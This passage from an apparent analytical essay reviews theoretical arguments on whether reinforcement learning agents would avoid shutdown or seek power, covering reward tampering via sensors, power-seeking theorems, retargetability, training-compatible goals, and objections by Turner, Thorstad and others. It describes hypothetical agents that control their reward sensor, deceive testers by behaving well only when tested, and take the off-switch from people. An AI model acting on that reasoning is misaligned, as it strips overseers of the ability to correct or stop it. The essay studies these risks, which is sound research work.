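Byrnes's argument therefore assumes an agent that plans with a model of the world, gets nearly all its behaviour from reinforcement learning, and is capable enough to outwit its developers. Byrnes does not apply the argument to the language models of early 2025. Their apparent kindness seemed to Byrnes to be some evidence of real kindness, because they had inherited it from human text. In the later post *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language, which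 makes it harder to say what they mean. Silver and Sutton's neural network is meant to avoid this problem, but someone still has to specify how to train it.

### Reward as a message

Byrnes's agents exploit flaws in what the designers chose to measure. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that problems can arise even when the measurement has always been accurate. Reward is a signal of how well things are going, and an agent that has to learn what earns reward can't tell from the signal alone whether to improve how things are going or just the signal.

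Suppose a science agent's reward comes from a sensor that measures carbon dioxide. So far, the reward has gone up whenever the air got cleaner. All the data fit two hypotheses, that reward depends on the air and that it depends on the number the sensor sends. The agent can test them by briefly holding a filter over the sensor. The reward rises, which rules out the first hypothesis. No observation could rule out the second, because the agent always receives the number the sensor sends. From then on, the best policy is to control the sensor and keep people from repairing it.

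The argument has six assumptions, and each could fail for some kinds of agent:

| Assumption | An agent for which it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | One that performs well without ever considering where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | One that its designers keep close to human behaviour |
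| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis about the message | One that has only ever known a chessboard |
| Testing the two hypotheses costs little | One with a short horizon |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably interfere with the reward | One in a sealed room with few ways to act |
| It can beat weaker opponents where winning is possible | One that is less capable than the people guarding it |

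An agent with a long stream of experience in the real world would satisfy the third, fourth and fifth assumptions better than most present systems. It would give up almost no reward during a brief test compared with what it could gain over years of higher reward, and it has many ways to act. Continual learning also matters, because an agent that can't change its behaviour after a test gains nothing from it. An agent that operates only in a simulated world might not satisfy the third or fifth assumption.

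The first assumption is the most disputed. It is meant to cover hypotheses about where reward comes from. Turner and others deny that training on reward generally produces agents that pursue reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter nevertheless conclude that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on all six assumptions. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold would be about 53%.

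This argument requires only that the reward pass through something the agent could get control of. All of Silver and Sutton's grounded signals meet this condition, because a sensor, an exam mark or a user's rating is as much a part of the world as the thing it measures. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, the argument doesn't depend on how many reward functions favor seeking power, so it would apply even if most other goals gave no reason to seek it.

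Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss imitation and myopia as possible remedies. Byrnes also considers a short horizon, such as a reward for improving the user's fitness over the next hour, and agrees that it might remove much of the motive to take control. But it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton promise. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting for the same reason and thinks, with regret, that highly capable AI will probably need long-term goals, which Silver and Sutton welcome.

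*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to "long-term planning agents", whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. It argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. This assumes that an agent is capable enough to find and carry out a plan to do so, and that it pursues its goal over a long enough period to benefit from the plan. The argument would cover an agent that learned from a stream of experience and looked a year ahead, but not one that learned for years while looking only 100 minutes ahead.

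They also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that gains from deceiving people also gains from behaving well in a test, if it can recognize one. And testers could find out whether it would take control only by giving it a real opportunity to do so. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Because a good test result would not show that an agent is safe, regulators would have to decide in advance which agents to prohibit, based on how developers train them and with what resources.

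## Does it matter that real agents are never optimal?

The shutdown theorem applies to optimal policies, which collect the highest possible return from every state. Outside toy problems, trained agents don't meet this condition, whether they learn in episodes or in a stream. A computer can find an optimal policy for a small grid world, but nobody has one for chess, let alone for running a business. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They still expected their main conclusions to hold for real agents, but left the proof to later work.

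### Why an optimal agent may be the wrong model

Some of the strongest advocates of agents that learn from experience don't expect those agents to become optimal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) say that one of the field's dogmas is the idea that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. They trace it partly to the Markov decision process. Every such process has an optimal policy, so researchers naturally design agents to converge on it. They would prefer to study agents that never stop adapting, though they leave open how to measure progress when there is no optimum to reach. They quote Sutton's textbook, in which an agent always tries to increase its reward but need not reach the maximum.

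Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that the world is too complex for any agent to do more than approximate the best behaviour, a view they call the *big world hypothesis*. It applies most strongly to an agent that learns in the open world for years. Such an agent fits the theorems' assumption of a long horizon better than a game-playing program does, but it is further from the optimal behaviour they also assume.

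Critics also argue that optimal policies differ from real ones in more than skill. Suppose an agent is rewarded for opening a safe with a ten-digit combination. One possible policy enters the right digits on the first try, so it is optimal, but no amount of skill would let a safecracker do that. An early critic of the theorems told Turner that optimal policies are more like cheat sheets than like skill. The critic added that someone who knows almost nothing about the best way to play the video game StarCraft can still be sure that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, won't take over the world. If optimal and trained agents differ this much, we may not be able to infer anything about trained agents from a proof that optimal ones avoid shutdown.

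### Choosing without maximizing

Turner and Tadepalli replied in 2022 with similar results that don't require optimality. In their Pac-Man example, the player either dies to a ghost or survives to reach a cherry or an apple, and four of the six ways to assign the ratings 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes favour surviving. The player can use any procedure that turns the three ratings into a probability for each outcome. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from dying to surviving if, whenever it makes dying more likely than surviving, the same swap of ratings makes surviving more likely than dying.

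To prove this, let D be the number of ratings in the orbit for which the procedure favours dying, and S the number for which it favours surviving. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's in each of the D ratings gives a rating in the same orbit for which the procedure favours surviving. No two results coincide, because repeating the swap restores the original rating. Therefore S is at least as large as D.

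Swapping the ghost's number with the apple's gives a second set of ratings that favour surviving. For a player who picks the highest-rated outcome, the two sets don't overlap:

| Favours dying (ghost, cherry, apple) | Ghost and cherry swapped | Ghost and apple swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

S is then at least 2D, and n swaps with no overlap in their results give a ratio of at least n to 1. If the results overlap, the ratio can be lower. Suppose a strange procedure dies for the ratings (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), but survives for the other three. Both swaps turn each deadly rating into a safe one, but the six results include only three different ratings, so the split is even.

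This proof doesn't require the player to choose well. The next table shows how the chance of dying depends on the ghost's rating under several choice procedures. The noisy chooser, which researchers call Boltzmann-rational, picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(rating/T), where a higher T means more noise. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, here those rated at least 3.

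| Procedure | Ghost rated 10 | Ghost rated 5 | Ghost rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest rating | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest rating | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy choice, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Noisy choice, T = 10 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Random outcome | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always die | 1 | 1 | 1 |

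Every row except the last adds up to 1, apart from rounding, so the player dies a third of the time on average over the six ratings. This must be so because a procedure that uses only the ratings treats the three outcomes alike. Noise makes the decision harder to predict for any one rating but doesn't make dying more common overall.

Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version of the result for any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set of outcomes contains copies of the smaller one. It covers even an agent that picks the option with expected utility closest to 7, and one kind of *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from its best few per cent of options. Some researchers have proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers.

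The procedure that always dies is not retargetable, since no change to the ratings affects it. The same would be true of a machine that always shut down when told to. The results therefore point to making an agent's response to shutdown independent of its other goals, which removes the tendency to avoid shutdown, whereas making the agent optimize less hard does not.

### How much skill the tendency needs

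All the procedures in the table choose an outcome, and the example makes the large assumption that the player can reach whatever it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man player who picks a random final screen will usually have to survive for a while to reach it, whereas one who presses random buttons soon gets eaten.

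We can put numbers on this with the earlier choice between shutdown and nine other permanent states. Suppose the agent is farsighted, with γ close to 1, but its attempt to reach the best of the nine succeeds only with probability p. If it fails, it gets stuck in some other state. Let S be the reward of shutdown, M the best reward among the nine states, and F the reward of the state it reaches by failing. All the states' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The attempt is worth making if

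pM + (1−p)F > S

Since S is uniform, the chance of this is the average of the left-hand side. M averages 0.9 and F averages 0.5, which gives

P(avoiding shutdown is best) = 0.9p + 0.5(1−p) = 0.5 + 0.4p

An agent that always succeeds does best to avoid shutdown under 90% of reward functions. The figure is 70% for an agent that succeeds half the time and 54% for one that succeeds one time in ten.

If the route takes d steps and the agent gets each step right with probability q, then p is qᵈ. This is the earlier formula for discounting with q in place of γ, so mistakes have the same effect as a shorter horizon. For example, if an agent has γ = 0.999 and the route takes 100 steps, avoiding shutdown is the best choice under 86% of reward functions when the agent makes no mistakes, but under only 63% when it has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong.

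This agent is clumsy but judges its own chances correctly. Poor judgement also reduces shutdown avoidance only gradually. If the agent that always succeeds picked the worse of its two options a tenth of the time, it would avoid shutdown in 82% of cases instead of 90%. An agent therefore doesn't have to be optimal to tend to avoid shutdown, and the tendency grows as agents become more reliable over long tasks.

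### Learning to leave the first room

The agent in this calculation already knows its options, but a trained agent has to discover them. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The only item in the first room is a key, which the player needs to get out. Suppose designers reward the agent at the end of each episode according to the items it holds, and can choose the value of each item.

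DQN, the method that DeepMind researchers used in 2015 to learn many Atari games, scored zero on this one because it never picked up the key. It would therefore receive zero reward throughout training and learn the same behaviour whatever values the designers chose. Swapping the values could not get it out of the room, so its training is not retargetable in this respect.

A learner that could explore three more rooms might also finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. If it had learned to stay in the first room with the key, the key must have been worth more to it than the sword, and swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. If both items have positive values, holding both is best, so a good enough learner would leave even without the swap.

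The first room offers one kind of item, and the rest of the level offers the other three. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for an agent that exactly maximizes the value of its items and can explore the whole level, at least three times as many variants favour leaving the first room as staying. They expect similar behaviour from Go-Explore, an algorithm that is much better at exploring, but they did not run it.

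They do prove that one simple trial-and-error learner is retargetable from any one action to the other four. The learner chooses among five actions over 100 trials, picking at random with probability ε on each trial, and afterwards always takes the action that earned the most. It settles on the best action with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is 92% for ε = 0.1. But each action's reward arrives at once, so the learner never has to survive now to earn something later, and the proof doesn't show that learning by trial and error produces foresight.

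Turner and Tadepalli infer that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, meaning that a designer can get an agent to do more different things by changing its reward. If the designer rewards an agent for being at a game's starting screen, any reasonable method will teach it to stay there. If the reward is moved to the final screen, most methods fail because the agent never finds it, but a sufficiently good one teaches the agent to win. They think resisting shutdown also takes a sufficiently good method to learn. In their view, the agents of 2022 were safe because they couldn't learn such a complicated plan, not because it would have brought them no reward. Developers now train language models on tasks of a hundred turns, so that limitation is less reassuring than it was.

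The paper mixes theorems with forecasts, which carry very different weight:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A retargetable procedure chooses from the larger set of outcomes for most goal inputs | Proof |
| Any choice by expected utility alone is retargetable towards a set that contains copies of the smaller one | Proof |
| The learner with five actions is retargetable | Proof |
| An exact maximizer of item values tends to leave the first room | Proof, from a description of the game |
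| DQN's training can't be retargeted out of the first room | Inference from its published score |
| Go-Explore is highly retargetable | Expectation |
| Better training methods are generally more retargetable | Speculation |
| Advanced agents will have goals that vary with their reward, and most will seek power | Speculation |

The claim about better methods is plausible, since a method that gave the same behaviour for every reward would be of little use. But a method is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another. A method might be able to turn the same model into a translator or a mathematician, depending on the reward, and still always produce a model that accepts shutdown. A generally useful method has to be able to produce different skills, but it doesn't obviously have to be able to produce models that resist shutdown.

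### What an imperfect agent might do instead

A weak agent may also seek power in a different place from an optimal one. Turner and colleagues give an example in their appendix on agents that can't find the best policy. There, they compute POWER by averaging the returns of the policies such an agent would actually use.

In the example, an agent can go to a left or a right state. Each has an astronomical number of actions, a number with about ten billion digits. On the left, half the actions lead to one permanent state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third permanent state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The choice resembles one between a corridor with two open doors and a corridor with one open door and two combination locks. With uniform random rewards and γ close to 1, the POWER of each side is:

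| | For an optimal agent | For an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | 3/4 | 1/2 |

An optimal agent gains more power by going right, but a realistic learner gains more by going left. A learner that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the starting state. This rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and would rise to 5/6 if it somehow found the other two. So a theorem about optimal agents may correctly predict that real agents keep options open but be wrong about which ones.

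An agent can be nearly optimal and never resist shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 in each episode if it delivers its parcel, and people switch it off during one episode in a thousand. A robot that never resists earns 99.9% of the maximum, while one that always resists but drops one parcel in a hundred earns 99%. The compliant robot is closer to the optimum. This is consistent with the theorems, which are about how many reward functions favour an action, not how much reward is at stake.

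This comfort depends on the robot's return starting afresh with the next episode. Suppose instead that the robot runs in a single continuous stream, earns 1 per step with γ = 0.999, and lets people switch it off for good after 100 steps. It then gets only about 10% of the return it would have earned by running forever. In a stream, a policy that accepts an early permanent shutdown is therefore far from optimal, unless its reward function compensates for the shutdown. Allowing for imperfect agents weakens the argument much more for agents with short episodes than for the long-running agents that Silver and Sutton propose.

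### Doubts about reward as a goal

How close an agent comes to the maximum reward matters less if it isn't pursuing reward. Turner (2022) made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner and Tadepalli cite the essay in a footnote to their paper, where they acknowledge using "reward function" somewhat loosely to describe what a trained agent wants.

In the essay, a *reward optimizer* is an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A rubbish-collecting robot would be one if it preferred a dirty floor with a reward to a clean floor without one. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce such agents, because reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. When a person presses a button to reward the robot for putting a can in the bin, the update strengthens computations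 such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but none of the computations that have guided the robot so far give it a reason to want that.

One counterargument comes from convergence theorems, which prove that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that these theorems require conditions that fail in the real world, such as the agent trying every action. If people learned by such an algorithm, and a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, they would all end up travelling there to take it. But people can decline to try the drug, and an agent that did try every action would soon destroy itself.

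Another argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet they mostly don't want that for its own sake. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal of a maze, and the goal is the only red object there, training equally favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red things.

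The essay also uses instrumental convergence to argue against reward-seeking. A robot that wants clean floors can foresee that pressing the button would make it want something else, and the floors would then stay dirty. The familiar drive to protect one's goals therefore gives it a reason not to press the button. A footnote quotes a remark by Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with much of the thinking behind the essay, that such an AI would probably still want to control the button, to stop people from changing its values. So even a robot that doesn't care about reward has a motive to take power from the people who train it.

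### What Turner still holds, and the replies

Turner later conceded to the early critic of the theorems that it had been misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and that failing to listen had made Turner's work much less useful. But Turner still thought the theorems were interesting when applied to goals that an agent represents internally, over outcomes in its own model of the world. In that interpretation, the agent's goal replaces the reward function, and the futures it can foresee replace the real environment. A planner with a learned goal could then meet the theorems' conditions without ever thinking about reward.

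Abel and colleagues cite a result that a reward function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The axioms require a definite ranking of any two outcomes and exclude some kinds of caution about risk. A trained agent's goals might not satisfy the axioms, in which case a count over reward functions would leave those goals out.

Turner has since withdrawn one argument from the essay. In 2022 Turner assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals. But a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it without prompting. Turner still holds that reward isn't by definition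 an agent's goal and that reward functions don't describe goals in realistic settings.

The main reply is that the essay's claim depends on the algorithm. The writer Gwern argues, according to the online question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A common example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches ahead for the moves most likely to win. Turner accepts part of this, and a note from September 2023 restricts *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. Turner also agrees in the essay that AIXI, the ideal learner mentioned earlier, explicitly maximizes reward, but denies that real training leads towards anything like AIXI.

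The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which developers commonly use to train language models, though it leaves open the effect of pretraining. It does not cover the agents that Silver and Sutton propose, which would plan with a model of the world and so are more likely to pursue reward. Even these agents would usually compare plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which reflects what earned reward in the past and can be wrong in new situations.

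Retargetability is also less vulnerable to this objection than the 2021 theorems are, because it is a property of the training process. Suppose that rewarding a robot for collecting cans produces one that pursues cans, and rewarding it for collecting leaves produces one that pursues leaves. Neither robot pursues reward, but changing the reward changes which outcomes the trained robot brings about. If a robot must be switched on to collect either, both robots have a reason to stay on. It is an open question whether real training turns different rewards into different lasting goals. Turner and Tadepalli support the claim that it does only with an analogy, that changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

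Distance from the optimum is therefore the weaker half of the objection. It matters for short episodes and for agents that can't find the routes an optimal agent would take, but less as agents become more reliable and run for longer. The doubt about whether reward becomes the agent's goal is harder to answer. The basic case for instrumental convergence still holds, since a robot that wants clean floors has as much reason to stay on as one that wants reward. But the theorems count reward functions, and those counts can't be applied directly to trained agents. Even if avoiding shutdown is optimal for nine in ten reward functions, the share of trained agents that would avoid it may be different, because it depends on which goals they acquire from the rewards developers actually use.

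## Do counts over possible goals tell us what a trained agent will do?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) brings the theorems closer to trained agents by counting only the goals that an agent could have learned in training. It assumes that an agent learns a goal during training, that a reward function can represent this goal, and that the goal may differ from the reward the developers used. An agent's *training-compatible goals* are the goals under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal.

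In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

### Swapping rewards that training left open

Suppose a trained agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. It receives the reward for shutting down only once, and no reward is negative. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from this situation to any state it visited in training. They argue that the rewards of the new states did not affect its training, so a goal that is compatible with the training remains compatible if those rewards are swapped among the new states.

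For example, the agent might be able to either shut down or stay forever in one of two rooms, with γ = 0.8. One of its compatible goals assigns a reward of 10 to shutdown, 1 to the first room and 0.5 to the second. Counting from the next step, staying in the first room is worth 1/(1−0.8) = 5, so shutting down is best. Swapping the 10 and the 1 makes the first room worth 50 and shutdown worth 1. Swapping the 10 and the 0.5 instead makes the second room worth 50 and shutdown worth 0.5. Of the six ways to assign these rewards, shutting down is best in two and staying in a room is best in four.

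The general proof works the same way. Take any state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Let R be that state's reward, S the reward for shutdown, and V the number of visits to the state, discounted by γ. If shutting down is best, S must be at least V·R, because the agent could earn that much by going to the other state instead. So if V is above 1, S is larger than R. Swapping the two rewards makes the other state worth at least V·S and shutdown worth only R, so shutting down is no longer best.

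If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that don't. No two of these partners are the same, because you can tell from the position of the largest number which swap produced a given partner. So at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

The true share can be much higher. With rewards of 10, 8 and 5 in the example above, shutdown is not the best choice under any of the six goals. If there is only one room, and its reward and the shutdown reward are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability (1−γ)/2. That is 10% at γ = 0.8 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99. The theorem guarantees only that the probability is at most 50%. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown gave reward forever, which made it better relative to the alternatives.

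The horizon determines which states count towards n. If the agent can stay in a state but needs d extra steps to reach it, then V = γᵈ/(1−γ), so the state counts only if γᵈ is greater than 1−γ:

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest d that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 6,904 |

The agent's reach is longer than its effective horizon because a single reward at shutdown is small compared with an endless series of rewards elsewhere. Its reach is shorter if it can't stay in the state it gets to. At γ = 0.9, a state that it can revisit only every tenth step is within reach up to d = 4.

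Suppose a building has three rooms next to the agent, twenty more that take 15 extra steps to reach, and two hundred that take 300 extra steps. At γ = 0.8, only the nearest three count, and the guaranteed share is 75%. It rises to 96% at γ = 0.9 and 99.6% at γ = 0.99.

### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. A longer horizon and richer experience affect them differently:

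| Assumption | With a longer horizon | With richer experience |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal in training | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible ones | No change | Less plausible |
| There are finitely many states and actions | No change | No change |
| No reward is negative | No change | No change |
| The discount factor γ is high | Holds more often | No change |
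| The new situation leads to no state visited in training | No change | Holds less often |

The fourth assumption matters because an agent with only negative rewards may shut down to stop its losses, and swapping two of those rewards may not change that. The last assumption is the hardest to reconcile with Silver and Sutton's proposal, because an agent that has spent years in the world will rarely be in a situation where it can't reach anything familiar.

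The proof also seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training by acting differently, a condition missing from the list. Suppose an open door had connected the training rooms to the new ones. Walking through it would then have been optimal under a goal that gave a huge reward to a new room. The agent stayed in the training rooms, so this goal would not be training-compatible, and the swap would have produced a goal that doesn't belong in the count.

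Separate game levels, as in CoinRun, meet this condition. A single stream of experience doesn't, because the agent could in principle have reached anything it meets later at an earlier point. A higher γ makes the problem worse, since a farsighted agent would have gone through the door even for a distant room. This offers little reassurance in practice, because a real learner may never have tried the door, and its training would then have done nothing to rule out the goal.

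### Are the remaining goals equally likely?

The theorem holds if swapping rewards between unvisited states leaves a goal's probability unchanged, even if some compatible goals are more probable than others. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that leading AI systems don't meet this condition.

Thorstad gives the example of a person who finds an unattended pet albino snake. They could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. They have never been in this situation, but they will almost certainly walk away, and adding more bad options to the list hardly changes that. If the equal-likelihood assumption held for them, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each option added. The assumption fails for people because they have learned about theft and cruelty in general. Thorstad cites evidence that language models also learn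 general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

Suppose an agent has learned to comply with shutdown requests in fifty buildings, and then enters a fifty-first with nine rooms where it could stay. A goal that values shutdown in every building except this one fits the training but needs an exception. If each exception takes ten extra bits to describe, and each bit halves the chance that training produces the goal, then a goal with an exception is 1,024 times less likely than the plain rule. The nine such goals, one for each room, together have a chance of less than 1%, whereas the theorem would give them at least 90%.

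Generalization can also work against people. If an agent always earned more by carrying on, and nobody asked it to stop during training, then the simplest goal that fits its training may favour carrying on in the new building too. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and thinks that adding more could improve safety, but denies that the theorem is evidence for this worry. I think that is right, because the agent's behaviour in the new building depends on what its training contained and very little on the number of rooms.

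Richer experience therefore strengthens the objection, as long as the experience includes situations where shutting down was the right thing to do. A longer horizon doesn't affect the objection, because γ changes what an agent with a given goal will do but not whether the swapped goals are equally likely.

In an earlier paper on power-seeking, Thorstad raises a more general version of this objection against Turner and colleagues. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who likes robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more permutations that favor crime without making crime much more likely. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by saying which alternatives training leaves open, but their argument still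 requires those alternatives to be about equally likely.

Thorstad also thinks that broad training narrows the range of goals an agent might wrongly learn. In one experiment by other researchers, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a mistake. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer fast, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands the problem but weaker evidence about what it would do in a long task, because Byrnes's distinction between recognizing distress and caring about it applies here too.

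The theorem also leaves out the effect of the shutdown request on the agent. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to, because the command changes what it prefers. Thorstad uses this example against a different shutdown theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, but it also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's setting. An agent can learn from a shutdown request what people want and that carrying on may have terrible results. If it cares about either, it has a new reason to stop. Richer experience should help it understand what the request implies, though a longer horizon gives it more to lose by complying.

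Developers can also try to remove the horizon's influence on shutdown directly. Thorstad describes a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In one such world, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The trained agent chooses at random whether to press the button, and collects as many coins as it can in either case. The training worked well in these grids, but the agent remains indifferent even if the longer run would bring a thousand more coins. Thorstad worries that exaggerated fears about shutdown could lead developers to accept this drawback unnecessarily.

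### From staying on to taking over

Even a theorem that correctly predicted shutdown avoidance would fall well short of showing that an agent would try to disempower humanity, which is the conclusion most people care about. Thorstad points out that people usually bring up resistance to shutdown to answer the suggestion that we could simply switch off a dangerous system. Such resistance explains why a system that tried to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. More POWER helps an agent achieve its goals, whether those are saving the whales or drinking green tea.

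A long horizon makes this inference easier. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and at each step there is a 1% chance that people switch it off for good. It can remove this risk by taking the switch away from them, which takes m steps without reward. If we ignore the risk during those steps, taking the switch gives the agent more expected discounted reward when γᵐ/(1−γ) is greater than 1/(1−0.99γ). At γ = 0.9, it isn't worth even one step. At γ = 0.99 it is worth up to 68 steps, and at γ = 0.999 up to 2,395. But this calculation assumes the agent cares only about its own reward, and Thorstad questions whether a trained agent would be so indifferent to people. This objection is weaker if experience teaches the agent how to take the switch, but stronger if it teaches the agent to care about the people holding it.

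Thorstad also asks whether designers could easily fix the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, Turner and colleagues' results imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. For example, with nine permanent states outside, 91 inside and independent random rewards, entering is best for a farsighted agent in 91% of cases.

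One could accept this result, but then designers could solve the shutdown problem by building a dream world. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, so their number shouldn't matter. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but notes that it also undermines the original count. If a hundred dream states can be worth no more than one, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

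The log file discussed earlier caused the same problem. Counting only goals about the outside world would again largely restore the case for avoiding shutdown, but it requires some knowledge of the goals, which the theorems were supposed not to need. A longer horizon doesn't help, since the count favors Dreamland at every γ if its paths match those outside step for step. Richer experience makes an agent more likely to treat the dream states as equivalent, which strengthens the objection to counting them.

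### Random desires and random power

Some philosophers have reformulated the argument without reward functions. In Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the agent is an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Sia is no more likely to favour one outcome than another. Strong likes are as probable as equally strong dislikes, and we can't infer how Sia feels about one outcome from how it feels about others. Sia may also have desires about its own actions. For instance, it might want to calculate digits of π and not want to stop to turn people into raw material.

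In a single decision between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. With three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. An option with a known outcome might be wonderful or terrible, but a gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it usually lies nearer the middle. For example, if Sia's desires follow a normal distribution and the options are one certain outcome and two coin tosses, each between different outcomes, the certain outcome is best 37% of the time and each coin toss 32%.

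This bias doesn't clearly favour the means on Bostrom's list. For example, better reasoning might make Sia's future choices harder to foresee, and if Sia is very disruptive, its survival may leave more to chance than its death. For decisions in several stages, Gallow finds two further biases, one towards keeping one's present desires, which is on Bostrom's list, and one towards having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

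Having more choices and leaving less to chance can conflict when the choice is about shutdown. Suppose that shutdown has a known outcome, while staying on leads to several later options. With normally distributed desires as before, the chance that staying on is best is:

| Later options | Each has a known outcome | Each is a gamble over ten equally likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
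| 10 | 91% | 68% |

A longer horizon usually adds later options, which weakens Gallow's objection, but it also makes the results of those options harder to predict. Experience improves the predictions, so an agent with both a long horizon and experience would be closer to the left-hand column than an agent with a long horizon alone, though only if its desires really were random.

Tarsney also starts from random goals but thinks there is "an important kernel of truth" in the claim about power. For Tarsney, an agent's power is the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Four ways to compare two options give results of different strength:

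| The more powerful option offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the other option's lotteries and some others | More likely than not |
| Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | Certain |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some others | At least as likely as not |
| Lotteries that extend beyond such a copy in every direction | More likely than not |

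General-purpose resources such as money or computing power roughly fit the second row, because they can raise the chance of success at almost anything. An agent will therefore accept a small enough risk to get them. Information an agent can get without giving anything up never reduces its range of lotteries, since the agent can always ignore it.

Real choices are rarely so tidy, because most actions close off something that another would have left open. Tarsney's proof that no predictive definition of power can rank every pair of options uses an example like this one. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Their expected values depend on how easily the agent is satisfied:

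| | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

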